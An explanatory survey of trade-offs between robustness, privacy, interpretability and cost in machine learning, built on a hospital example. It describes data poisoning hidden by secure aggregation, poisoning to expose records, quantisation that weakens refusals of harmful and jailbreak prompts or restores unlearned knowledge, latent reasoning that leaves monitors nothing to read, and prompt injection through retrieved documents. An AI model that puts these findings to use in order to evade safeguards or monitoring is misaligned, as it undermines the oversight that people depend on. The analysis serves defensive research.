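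PixelDP does not protect training records. Its noise hides the difference between two "databases", which are two versions of the scan that the hospital wants to classify. The network's weights come from ordinary training and can depend on Anna's scan as much as any other network's can. Song and colleagues confirmed this by attacking a PixelDP network for CIFAR-10. Membership inference was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 56 to 57% for an undefended network (the paper gives two figures). A single epsilon on a product's label could refer to a guarantee for either the training records or the scan being classified. A developer who wants both guarantees has to add noise for each, as *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) proposes.

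### Federated learning hides the poison too

Because the updates that hospitals send in federated learning can reveal patients' data, many systems use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Suppose three hospitals want to send the updates 2, 3 and 40, and the last one is poisoned. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. With the secrets 17, −9 and 30, the server receives

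$$2 + 17 - 9 = 10, \qquad 3 - 17 + 30 = 16, \qquad 40 + 9 - 30 = 19$$

The sum is still 45, so the server computes the correct average of 15. With access to the original updates, it could detect the 40 and use the median, 3, instead, but masking hides that outlier.

The simplest remedy is to limit the size of each update. *ByzSFL* (2025) reports that secure systems had mostly implemented only basic checks of this kind. If the limit were 5, the attacker could send 5 instead of 40, and the average would be 3.3. That does much less damage in one round, but the attacker can repeat it every round.

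*Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021) proposes another compromise, dividing the participants into random groups. ("Byzantine" participants may send anything.) With 100 hospitals in 20 groups of five, the server sees 20 group averages and can discard the strange ones. Three attackers can spoil at most three groups. This takes little extra computing, but each update is mixed with only four others, and discarding an attacker's group also discards the updates from its honest hospitals.

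Cryptography can avoid this compromise because the server needs only an assessment of each update, not the update itself. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) splits each update into secret shares, which the participants use to calculate the distances between updates and so reveal outliers. Other systems use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a hospital prove that it followed a rule without showing its data. In ByzSFL, each hospital calculates the weight its own update should get and proves that the calculation is correct. The ByzSFL paper says that no existing method combined secure aggregation with robustness to Byzantine participants, but *ByzSecAgg* and *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) had each proposed one.

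The proofs take extra computing and communication. The 2024 system's overhead reportedly doesn't rise sharply as more participants join. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the size of the proofs grows with the number of parameters times the number of participants. For 50 hospitals and a million parameters, that would be about 50 million elements, or 1.6 gigabytes at 32 bytes each, ignoring constants. A billion parameters would take 1.6 terabytes. The system uses only linear operations and comparisons because clustering and sorting are much harder to prove. A competing defence without this restriction gave better average results under attack. The conflict is therefore mostly due to the computing required, and no theorem rules out resolving it.

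Even a perfect proof doesn't show why an update is unusual. A hospital that treats rare diseases may send updates that are very different from everyone else's, and a defence that discards outliers would remove exactly the data the shared model lacks.

### Poisoning that exposes other people

An attacker can also poison training data to learn about someone else's record. *Truth Serum* (2022) showed that poisoning less than 0.1% of the training data could make attacks on chosen records 10 to 100 times more effective. The attacker might add several copies of Anna's scan with the wrong label. The model learns that label if her real record isn't in the data. If her record is there, it is the only copy with the correct label, so it has an unusually large effect on the model's answer.

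In an invented example, a model gives the right diagnosis for Anna's scan with a probability of 0.90 if it trained on her record and 0.85 if it didn't. If an attacker poisons the training data, the probabilities might be 0.40 and 0.05, which would make it much easier to tell whether her record was used. A privacy test on clean data would not reveal this risk.

Differential privacy still protects a hospital's data when another participant poisons the training to extract that data from the finished model, because the guarantee holds for every dataset, including one full of false records. Secure aggregation keeps the server from reading the hospital's updates, but it doesn't protect against this attack, and it also hides the attacker's poisoned updates.

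## What making models cheaper does to the other three goals

Private training, encrypted inference and robustness certificates all make a model more expensive. Developers also turn finished models into cheaper ones. The cheaper model usually keeps most of the original's capability, which developers tend to check first, but it may lose some of its robustness, privacy or interpretability.

### How developers cut the cost

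Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. At 4 bits it takes up 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap graphics card. The model also generates text faster, because the chip reads fewer bytes for each token. The actual saving is slightly smaller, because the file also stores a scale for each group of weights. A common format averages 4.5 bits per weight, or 4.5 gigabytes for this model.

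The simplest method rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. A weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3 at 4 bits and 0.3375 at 8 bits. Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to limit the damage from rounding.

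Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network. Scattered zeros do little to speed up chips, so developers often remove two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that Nvidia's chips can process faster. Pruning is meant to save money, whereas Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse weights to make models readable, at a much higher cost.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". In soft distillation, the student learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token $y$ by minimising

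$$\sum_y p_T(y)\,\log\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. In hard distillation, the student trains only on text that the teacher wrote.

Developers can also cut the cost of models that reason before they answer by training them to write out less of their reasoning, or to reason in their activations instead of in text.

### Moderate and extreme compression

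*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested five compression methods on three leading language models of the time. Quantising a model to 4 bits preserved its trustworthiness, but quantising to 3 bits or pruning half of the weights significantly reduced it. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the loss.

*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast between quantisation and pruning in newer models. It scores robustness by averaging results on altered, noisy and unfamiliar text.

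| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| Original | 67.1% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 68.1% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 67.7% |
| Pruned without a fixed pattern | 58.6% |
| Pruned by two in every four weights | 53.4% |

The pruned versions in the table were made with SparseGPT. Another pruning method lowered the robustness of Llama-3.1-8B from 71.6% to 47.3%. The model's overall trust score fell only from 59.5% to 55.3% because its fairness score doubled. A hospital that looked only at the overall score would miss most of the damage.

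Quantising to 3 bits did less harm than the 2024 results would suggest. Robustness fell from 69.4% to 67.0% in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and hardly changed in a 3-billion-parameter model. Compressing a larger model can work better than using a small one. At 4 bits, the 1.5-billion-parameter model takes up about 0.75 gigabytes and scored 67.3%. An uncompressed 0.5-billion-parameter model from the same family takes up 1 gigabyte and scored 62.4%.

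A 3-billion-parameter model's robustness rose from 68.8% to 69.9% after distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher scored lower, at 67.1%, and Lin and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on the same examples without a teacher, so the extra training may explain the gain.

Even quantising to 4 bits can do serious damage if a model is small enough. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, quantised two Qwen3 models. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 4.4 points on a test of general knowledge and complied with 53.7% of deceptive requests, up from 42.7%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 9% of a set of programming problems, down from 41%. It also seemed to comply with 77.6% of harmful requests, up from 56.7%, but a separate check flagged 42% of its answers as incoherent. Because these two figures add up to more than 100%, at least 19% of the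 answers must have counted as both compliant and incoherent, so part of the apparent rise in compliance may come from incoherent answers.

### Testing the model that people will use

Compression can leave a model robust to altered text but make it refuse fewer dangerous requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantised versions of six models with less compressed ones. Of the 11 versions made with GPTQ or AWQ, 7 refused harmful requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often, although the quality of their ordinary answers improved or fell by less than 2 points. Refusals fell most in Llama 3.2 1B compressed with GPTQ, which lost only 3 points of robustness in the tests by Lin and colleagues. None of the versions with 5 to 8 bits showed this pattern. Kadadekar used language models as judges and tested no model larger than about 7 billion parameters.

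Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, investigated why the results vary so much. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests that were phrased like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, continued with harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%, when Kaya began its reply with a few compliant words. A third model showed no significant change.

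Kaya then changed the original weights by the same amount in other ways. Shuffling the rounding errors or replacing them with random noise had almost no effect on average. Reversing the errors appeared to reverse the change in behaviour. With errors half as large, Llama was still 5.8 points less compliant, although its ability to predict text had hardly changed. The effect therefore depends on the particular rounding errors, and two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave differently. Another popular 4-bit format did not significantly change either model's behaviour.

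A hospital that tests the original model and then installs a 4-bit version hasn't tested the model it uses. It should give both versions the same prompts and compare how often they refuse, because single answers are too unstable. Even 8-bit versions changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of Kaya's prompts, while the overall rates stayed about the same. A randomised smoothing certificate for the original model doesn't apply to the 4-bit version either, because it covers only the network that classified the noisy copies of the input.

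Rounding or pruning a model trained with differential privacy can't weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as the method doesn't use private records as its sample data. This is because both are further calculations on a finished model.

### What compressed models remember

Without differential privacy, compression often reduces memorisation but rarely removes it. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) found that heavier pruning reduced memorisation more but also made language models worse at predicting text. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed only the attention heads that mattered least for a chosen benchmark. This left GPT-2 XL with 473 memorised passages in one test, compared with 330 after random removal. But random removal raised the model's perplexity from 10 to 147, so it probably reproduced fewer passages because it could barely generate text. Targeted removal preserved performance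 on the benchmark used to choose the heads, which is an easier test than a new benchmark would be.

The effect of quantisation on privacy depends on the attack. *Bits for Privacy* (Zhang, 2025) found that low-precision image classifiers were up to ten times less vulnerable to membership inference, though they were also less accurate. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) tested whether language models could still recite memorised passages after quantisation. At 4 bits, the largest model tested still recited most of them and lost only a few per cent of its capability. Larger models retained a larger share of the passages.

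Soft distillation seems to reduce memorisation more. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher with 12 billion parameters and a student with 1.4 billion on the same million passages. The student could reproduce 0.07% of them, compared with 0.33% for the teacher and 0.17% for a model of the student's size trained without distillation. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that this undistilled model had not, and the student memorised only 18 of them. A student trained by hard distillation memorised 2.7 times as many. Because the students trained on the same passages as the teacher, the experiment doesn't show what a teacher reveals about records missing from its student's training data.

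*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) reports the opposite pattern for hard distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's translations. The students produced 3.4% more exact matches with the original training data than ordinary models of the same size, and memorised 57% more on a test of whether training data could be extracted.

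Membership inference works on students too. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can sometimes detect a record without submitting it, by querying the model on other inputs where the record influenced its answers. According to *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025), teachers and students are about equally exposed overall, but students protect the actual training records less well. *Leaky Students* (Lu and Patterson, 2026) found leaks in a newer method, in which the student writes text and the teacher guides it using records that may be private.

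### How rounding can undo unlearning

Quantisation can bring back information that a developer has tried to remove. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge before quantisation and 83% after quantisation to 4 bits. Quantisation to 8 bits made little difference.

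The cause is the size of the rounding step. Suppose unlearning lowers a weight from 0.34 to 0.33. With the 8-bit step of 0.00625, the old and new weights round to 0.3375 and 0.33125, so the weight still changes after rounding. With the 4-bit step of 0.1, both round to 0.3, the same value the weight would have without unlearning. If the original weights are spread evenly, only about one in ten changes of this size produces a different 4-bit value.

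Unlearning methods make only small changes, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues tried making larger changes, but only to the parts most involved in the unwanted knowledge. In one test with the Harry Potter novels, this reduced a 4-bit model's score for reciting the books from 66 to 0. Its score for related knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 53 to 43.

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. They found none that achieved strong forgetting, kept the model highly capable and stopped 4-bit quantisation from restoring what had been forgotten. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that quantisation restored less, but the methods that resisted it had barely changed the model.

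No one has proved that this conflict is permanent, and newer methods appear to reduce it. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), forgetting largely survives 4-bit quantisation. *KUDA* (2026) reports a similar result with some loss of capability. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) makes forgetting less sensitive to small changes in the weights, at a comparable level of capability. But each paper tests its own method, and a developer who publishes an unlearned model can't control how others quantise it.

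### Whether explanations of the original still apply

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) tested whether features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the original model survived quantisation. At 6 bits, the model predicted text slightly better than the original, but only 51.3% of the active features survived. Strong features usually survived, and weak ones were the most likely to disappear. An explanation based on the original model may therefore describe features that the compressed model no longer uses.

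Pruning damages similar features. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) found that removing the smallest weights disrupted autoencoders most, while methods that also consider activations preserved them much better. A developer can train a new autoencoder for each compressed model, but this uses up part of the saving.

A quantised model can behave differently even when the relevant feature survives. Kadadekar found that the direction associated with refusal was almost unchanged in every quantised model tested, including those that had largely stopped refusing, so a developer who checked only that direction would have missed the problem.

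Pruning doesn't necessarily make a model easier to understand. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that a pruned image classifier had more modular weights, but its circuits for recognising each class were no smaller and overlapped as much as before.

### Reasoning with fewer words or none

Shortening a model's written reasoning reduces the computation needed for each answer. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) found that this usually worsened at least one of three measures of trustworthiness. One version of Qwen3-8B, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, stayed close to the original on all three, so the harm depends on how developers shorten the reasoning.

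In latent reasoning, a model feeds its activations back into itself instead of turning them into words. Hao and colleagues at Meta tested this with GPT-2 in 2024, using a method called Coconut. One token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 carries at most 16 bits of information. A latent step passes on 768 numbers, which can carry far more.

| Task | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
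| Mathematics problems | 42.9% correct in 25 steps | 34.1% correct in 8 steps |
| Logic puzzles that require planning | 77.5% correct in 49 steps | 97.0% correct in 14 steps |

Latent reasoning reduced the number of steps by about 70% in both tasks, but made the model, GPT-2, less accurate at mathematics. A step is one written token or one latent thought, and the counts include the answer. GPT-2 is small and old, so the reduction may be very different in current systems.

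Latent reasoning produces no written steps for a monitor to read, so the developer loses an easy though imperfect check. Linear probes can still examine the activations, but only for properties chosen in advance. A doctor who doubted a model's diagnosis would have no written reasoning to examine.

### Small models for a single task

A model built for one task can be cheap and also help meet several of the other goals. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. They used an additive model with a few terms for pairs of inputs, so doctors could plot everything it had learned. It was at least as accurate as less readable methods.

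The plots showed that the model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Pneumonia patients with asthma had received more intensive care, so fewer of them had died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have endangered these patients by depriving them of that care. Because the model was interpretable, doctors could see the misleading term and remove it.

Nori and colleagues added differential privacy to models of this kind in 2021 and found that the models lost surprisingly little accuracy. Doctors can also correct mistakes caused by the noise that differential privacy adds, without weakening the privacy guarantee. The models are small enough to run on an ordinary computer inside the hospital, so no outside company needs to see a patient's data. Such a model produces only a risk score, so nobody can prompt it to give dangerous advice, but someone who falsifies a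 patient's measurements can still change the score.

The hospital gives up generality, because the model answers only one question from a fixed table of measurements. It can't read an X-ray, summarise a patient's history or explain a treatment. Each new question needs another model with its own data and checks.

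## Pursuing all four together: combined defences and research proposals

A hospital that wants to meet all four goals has to put several defences into one model, and a defence against one danger can increase another. Testing every combination is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for rules for predicting the side effects.

### Overfitting and memorisation as common causes

Duddu and colleagues, who surveyed these side effects, conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie them. A network can overfit without memorising, or memorise without overfitting. When the researchers trained a small network on artificial data in which the two classes lay close together, it memorised some records but still classified new ones correctly. When they added noise only to the test records, the network overfitted without memorising any records. They expect both overfitting and memorisation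 to occur in real applications.

They break these two causes down into factors, such as the amount of training data, and list how each factor relates to each defence and each risk. To predict a side effect, a developer looks for the factors that a defence and a risk share. The defence should increase the risk if both rise or both fall with a factor, and reduce it if one rises and the other falls.

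The table shows how this applies to adversarial training and membership inference. A feature is stable if its link with the label stays the same when the data change. The decision boundary is where the model switches from one diagnosis to another.

| Shared factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training data | Works better | Works less well | Lower |
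| More rare cases | Works less well | Works better | Lower |
| Reliance on stable features | Increases it | Works less well | Lower |
| Different behaviour on training records | Increases it | Works better | Higher |
| Distance of training records from the boundary | Increases it | Works less well | Lower |
| More parameters | Works better | Works better | Higher |

Four of the six factors suggest a lower risk, but Song and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised it sharply, so simply counting factors gives the wrong answer. Duddu and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to factors that the defence changes and the attack exploits. Adversarial training doesn't change how many scans the hospital has, but it does make the model behave more differently on its training records than on other records, and membership inference relies on that difference. The correction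 is sensible, but applying it takes an expert, and in this case the experts already knew that the risk had risen.

The same method suggests that differential privacy makes evasion easier. DP-SGD tends to leave training records closer to the decision boundary and make the loss less smooth, and both help an attacker. Most experiments support this, though one study found that private models can be robust if the developer chooses the training settings well. Some private models look robust only because their gradients mislead gradient-based attacks, while other attacks still succeed. A hospital that trains a model privately should therefore retest the model's robustness with more than one kind of attack.

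### Two predictions and their tests

The survey lists 14 pairs of defence and risk that nobody had studied. Duddu and colleagues tested two of them, which they chose because they already had the necessary code. Both tests used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

The researchers first predicted that training a model to treat demographic groups alike would make it harder to reconstruct people's records from its outputs, since the outputs would differ less between groups. With ten features per person, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, while the model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. As the researchers also expected, the effect faded with more features, and it practically disappeared with 20 or 30.

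The second prediction was that explanations would reveal facts about the training data as a whole. An attacker saw only explanations and had to tell whether women made up 50% of the training records or some other share. For most shares, the attacks did better than guessing. When the alternative was 10% women, success with one explanation method fell from 81% with 15 features to 50% with 35, as predicted. But the attack succeeded 70% of the time against the largest model in another test, which apparently used all 42 features, so the decline may not be steady. The researchers didn't compare these attacks with one that used only the model's predictions, so they showed that explanations leak this information, but not that releasing them adds to what an attacker could already learn.

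Both predictions had the right direction, but random guessing would achieve that one time in four. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the framework's links are correlations. The framework has too few factors to predict several interactions that involve poisoning, and nearly all the evidence comes from classifiers. They expect it to extend to models that generate text, where the amount of data and the number of parameters should matter most, but they did not test this. They also do not include cost among their goals. For example, they suggest pruning or lower precision to reduce memorisation, but do not count the money saved or the robustness that pruning can destroy.

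### A rule for combining defences

A developer also needs to know whether two defences will still work in the same model. A common rule of thumb is that they will if they act at different stages (before, during or after training). *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) replaces this with DefCon, a rule based on why defences fail when combined.

If two defences act at the same stage, DefCon predicts a conflict when the second changes the whole model or dataset, because it may overwrite the first one's changes. If they act at different stages, it predicts a conflict when the first relies on a weakness that the second removes. For instance, a developer can plant a harmless backdoor in a model as a watermark, to prove ownership if someone steals it. A later defence against backdoors would remove the watermark.

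For three or more defences, the developer checks them in pairs and tries different orders within each stage.

Duddu and colleagues scored the rules by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a rule gets right. Guessing would score 50%. On eight pairs from earlier studies, DefCon scored 90% and the rule of thumb 40%. This wasn't an independent test, because they had refined DefCon using earlier work. They then tested 30 new pairs on image classifiers trained on photographs of clothes and faces. DefCon scored 81% and the rule of thumb 36%. Adjusting the settings removed one conflict that DefCon had missed, which raised its score to 86%.

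The rule of thumb did worse than guessing, so it was easy to beat. DefCon predicted five of the eight conflicts among the new pairs, and all five were between a watermark and a defence against poisoning, the kind of conflict it was designed to find. It missed a conflict that matters more to the hospital, between a defence against poisoning and a defence against evasion. Pruning away backdoors after adversarial training reduced accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 46.0% on clothes and from 37.4% to zero on faces. No combination of settings the researchers tried fixed this.

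The study left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, including the pairing of adversarial training and DP-SGD. DefCon predicts that these two will conflict, but only if the developer combines their standard versions. Other researchers have rewritten the training objective to include both defences and report better results.

Duddu and colleagues say that the extra computation for combined defences is the sum of what each one adds. That is reasonable when the defences act at different stages, but the increases can multiply when two defences change the same training step. If adversarial training makes each update take nine times as much computation and privacy requires batches 20 times as large, an update with both takes about 180 times as much.

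The researchers also tested six combinations of three defences, which they say no earlier work had done. One combined adversarial training, explanations and a watermark. The clothing model kept its accuracy under attack, at 79.4%, but the error in its explanations was 0.96, compared with 0.12 for an undefended model. On faces, the error fell from 0.59 to 0.17. The paper counts this combination as effective, so a combination it calls effective can still involve a large loss in one of the goals. None of the six included differential privacy.

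Studies of compressed models come closer to covering all four goals. In 2024, Hong and colleagues measured robustness and privacy at several levels of compression, which covers affordability, robustness and privacy but not interpretability. Lin and colleagues' 2026 tests of small models examined compression together with robustness and fairness. Few studies, if any, measure all four goals on one model.

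### A text model for a hospital

Suppose the hospital wants a language model that answers doctors' questions about a patient's notes and drafts discharge letters. It starts with an ordinary open model with 8 billion parameters and sets these requirements:

| Goal | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Capability | At least as good as the open model, and able to learn from the hospital's past patients |
| Interpretability | A faithful explanation of every answer |
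| Robustness | No instruction hidden in an incoming letter can change an answer |
| Privacy | An epsilon of at most 1 for each patient, and no outsider can read the notes |
| Cost | At most 25% more computing per answer than the unprotected model |

Learning from past patients conflicts with the limit on epsilon. Ramesh and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned GPT-J privately on new Wikipedia articles, it learned little or nothing from them, even with an epsilon of 8 or 16. Results may differ for medical notes, but the hospital wants a much stricter privacy guarantee and has few patients. VaultGemma's low scores suggest that training a whole model privately would work even less well.

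The hospital therefore doesn't train the model on its patients' records. It keeps them in a searchable store, and when a doctor asks about Anna, the software adds passages from her notes to the prompt. This meets the requirement on epsilon because the model's parameters contain nothing from the records, but the model can't learn from comparing thousands of patients.

If the hospital rents the hardware, a well-configured enclave hides the notes from the operator and reduces throughput by up to 3%. The hospital still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need for that trust, but it would multiply the computation for each answer by nearly 100,000.

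To catch hidden instructions, the hospital adds a linear probe and a classifier that checks suspicious cases. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added an overhead of 23%, and its figures for a system like the hospital's imply 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%, if both use the same baseline. The hospital would have to train its own version, because Anthropic's looks for questions about dangerous weapons. It also has to drop the word "no" from its requirement, because a certificate needs a limit on what the attacker may change, and whoever writes a letter can put anything in it. The hospital can only measure how often known attacks succeed.

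For explanations, the software can delete one passage at a time and check whether the answer changes. This is a fairer test than blanking out part of an X-ray, since language models often see shorter prompts in training. With ten passages and equally expensive repeats, explaining an answer takes ten extra runs. If the hospital does this for a share $s$ of its answers, the cost limit requires

$$1.03 \times 1.008 \times (1 + 10s) \le 1.25$$

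so $s$ can be at most about 2%. The hospital can explain one answer in fifty, perhaps those that a doctor questions. Explaining them all would multiply the computing by more than 11.

Even these explanations are limited. If two passages both mention Anna's penicillin allergy, deleting just one doesn't change the output, so the test wrongly suggests that neither mattered. The test also doesn't show how the model used a passage. A weight-sparse model could show more of this but would far exceed the cost limit, and a concept layer would explain only the last step.

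The hospital can multiply the increases in computing together, even though they come from different systems, because each is a ratio to an unprotected model. It can't combine the losses of capability this way, because a lower score on Wikipedia facts, a lower benchmark average and a higher refusal rate measure different things in different models. The hospital would have to measure the loss in its own finished system.

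At this budget, the hospital cannot require an explanation of every answer. If it also insists on learning from its past patients, it has to accept a weaker privacy guarantee or collect far more data.

### Learning stable or causal features

Some researchers hope to change what a model learns so that several goals become easier at once. Suppose hospital A uses portable X-ray machines only for patients too ill to walk. Predictions of pneumonia based on the type of machine are then correct 90% of the time, while those based on a shadow on the lung are correct 80% of the time. Hospital B uses portable machines for everybody, so predictions based on the type of machine are no better than chance there, but those based on the shadow are still 80% accurate.

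A model trained only at hospital A will rely more on the machine than on the shadow. Invariant risk minimisation, one of the methods that Duddu and colleagues suggest, trains on data from several sources and penalises relationships that differ between them, so the resulting model would rely more on the shadow. Its accuracy would be ten points lower at hospital A, which looks like a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but 30 points higher at hospital B.

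A model that relies on the shadow is also easier for doctors to understand, and it may be more private, because a model that works equally well on new patients reveals less about which patients it trained on. Tople, Sharma and Nori proved in 2020 that, under certain conditions, a model based on causes gets a stronger differential privacy guarantee from the same amount of noise. In their experiments, membership inference reached an accuracy of up to 80% against ordinary models but was close to guessing against causal ones. However, most of their data came from artificial systems whose causes they already knew.

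Real hospitals rarely know the causes in advance. The misleading link between asthma and a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, for example, could appear in every hospital that gives asthma patients more intensive care. A feature can therefore predict outcomes consistently across hospitals without causing them. Kumar and colleagues note that current methods can't reliably find such hidden influences without help from experts, and that small datasets make the problem harder.

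Relying on stable features can also worsen one kind of leak, because the survey by Duddu and colleagues reports that it makes it easier for attackers to infer properties of the whole training set, such as the share of women. And a model cannot work out the diagnosis for a rare group it has never seen from general rules about causes, so Feldman's argument for memorising rare cases still applies. Causal learning is promising for handling shifts between hospitals, but there is much less evidence that it can protect privacy in large models.

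### Giving each goal its own part

In the hospital's design, different parts of the system handle privacy, robustness and explanation, so the hospital can change each part without retraining the model. If Anna withdraws her consent, the hospital deletes her notes from the store and doesn't need an unlearning method to remove them from billions of weights. If someone has planted false information in a record, the hospital can delete that from the store too.

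Min, Gururangan and colleagues tested a store of this kind in *SILO Language Models* (2023). They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters only on text that was in the public domain or had a permissive licence, and let it consult other text in the store when it was used. On kinds of text missing from its training data, the store closed about 90% of the gap in text prediction between this model and one trained on a broader collection. Text prediction is easier to improve than medical reasoning, and searching the store takes time and computation for every answer.

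A store makes it easy to trace an answer to a document. If the document were in the training data, differential privacy would limit this tracing. Attribution still conflicts with privacy, because anyone who can search Anna's notes can read them. Her privacy therefore depends on access rules, which are easier to check than the weights of a neural network, but a single mistake could expose a whole record.

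The connections between parts also create new weaknesses, so testing each part alone is not enough. An attacker who can't change the model may still put instructions into a document that it will retrieve. A probe that worked on the original model may fail after the hospital compresses or retrains the model.

Developers could also build larger models with a readable structure. So far, concept layers look easier to scale than weight-sparse circuits. An auditor could use reliable concepts to check whether a model relies on a patient's ethnicity, but readability wouldn't stop the model from memorising records. Duddu and colleagues' reasoning implies that more parameters would make memorisation worse unless the training data grew too.

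### Checking a model without seeing it

A hospital that buys a model may have to take the seller's claims about it on trust, because the seller keeps the weights secret. A zero-knowledge proof could let the hospital check a claim without seeing the weights. The seller first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that those weights produced the output.

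The hospital can check such a proof much faster than it could repeat the calculation. Suppose the seller claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, gives $C$. The hospital picks a random list of numbers $r$ and checks whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

A wrong $C$ is extremely unlikely to pass the check if the numbers in $r$ are chosen at random from a large enough range. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 69 billion steps, while the check takes about 50 million. Zero-knowledge systems use related checks on hidden numbers, so the hospital never sees $A$, $B$ or $C$. Non-linear steps need other techniques.

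Producing the proof is the slowest step. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes, though newer systems may be faster. At that speed, proofs for 1,000 audit questions would take about ten days. A seller could do that once for each version of a model, but not for every answer it gives. The audit would show only that the hidden model passed this particular test, and the model might still be vulnerable to attacks the test left out.

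Privacy is harder to prove, because epsilon is a property of the training procedure. No test of the finished model can confirm that the developer added the promised noise. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues published proofs of training in 2024, but proving each training step took about 15 minutes for an image network with 10 million parameters and batches of 16. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps, the number used to train VaultGemma, would take almost three years even for the small image network.

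Secure hardware adds much less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, because enclaves slow training only slightly. An enclave can sign a statement that a certain program, run on data with a certain fingerprint, produced a certain model. *Laminator* (2024) uses such statements to support claims about a model's properties. But someone who extracts the signing key can forge them, while a zero-knowledge proof requires trust only in its mathematics and software. For now, hardware is the practical way to check how a large model was trained, and proofs suit small models and occasional audits.

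### What research agendas ask for

Public agendas often name several of these goals together. Kumar and colleagues' report on the 2023 workshop at the US National Science Foundation discusses robustness, explainability and computing costs as separate barriers to using AI in science, and mentions privacy mainly as an obstacle to sharing data. The report does call for measures beyond accuracy, including robustness and interpretability, so it supports measuring at least two of the goals together. It also asks for new federal programmes, but these would carry AI methods from one science to another.

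The US Executive Office of the President's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) makes a more direct case for combining goals. It calls for design methods that "consider multiple values, rather than one at a time" and mentions explainability and privacy as part of this work. It also calls for developers to give sustainability the same standing as performance and reliability. But the plan discusses computing costs under long-term research, privacy technologies under ethics, and protection from attacks under safety and security. An agency could follow it closely by funding three separate projects that never test the same model.

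The priorities have since changed. In April 2025 the government asked how to rewrite the plan to secure American leadership in AI, according to *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a new version and for a programme, led by the defence research agency DARPA, on interpretability, control and robustness. That September, a White House memo told agencies to prioritise data-efficient methods, interpretability and resistance to attacks, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). Data-efficient methods could make AI cheaper, so the memo touches on three of the four goals, but the list Axios quoted doesn't mention privacy.

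A research priority may also get little attention when the government carries out its wider plans. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* describes January 2026 testimony in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, reduced the Action Plan to three aims: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology. None of these requires a model to be interpretable, robust or private.

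In Britain, UKRI's call on sustainable AI combines efficiency with robustness, but a project under its separate call on explainable AI can succeed without making AI cheaper or more private.

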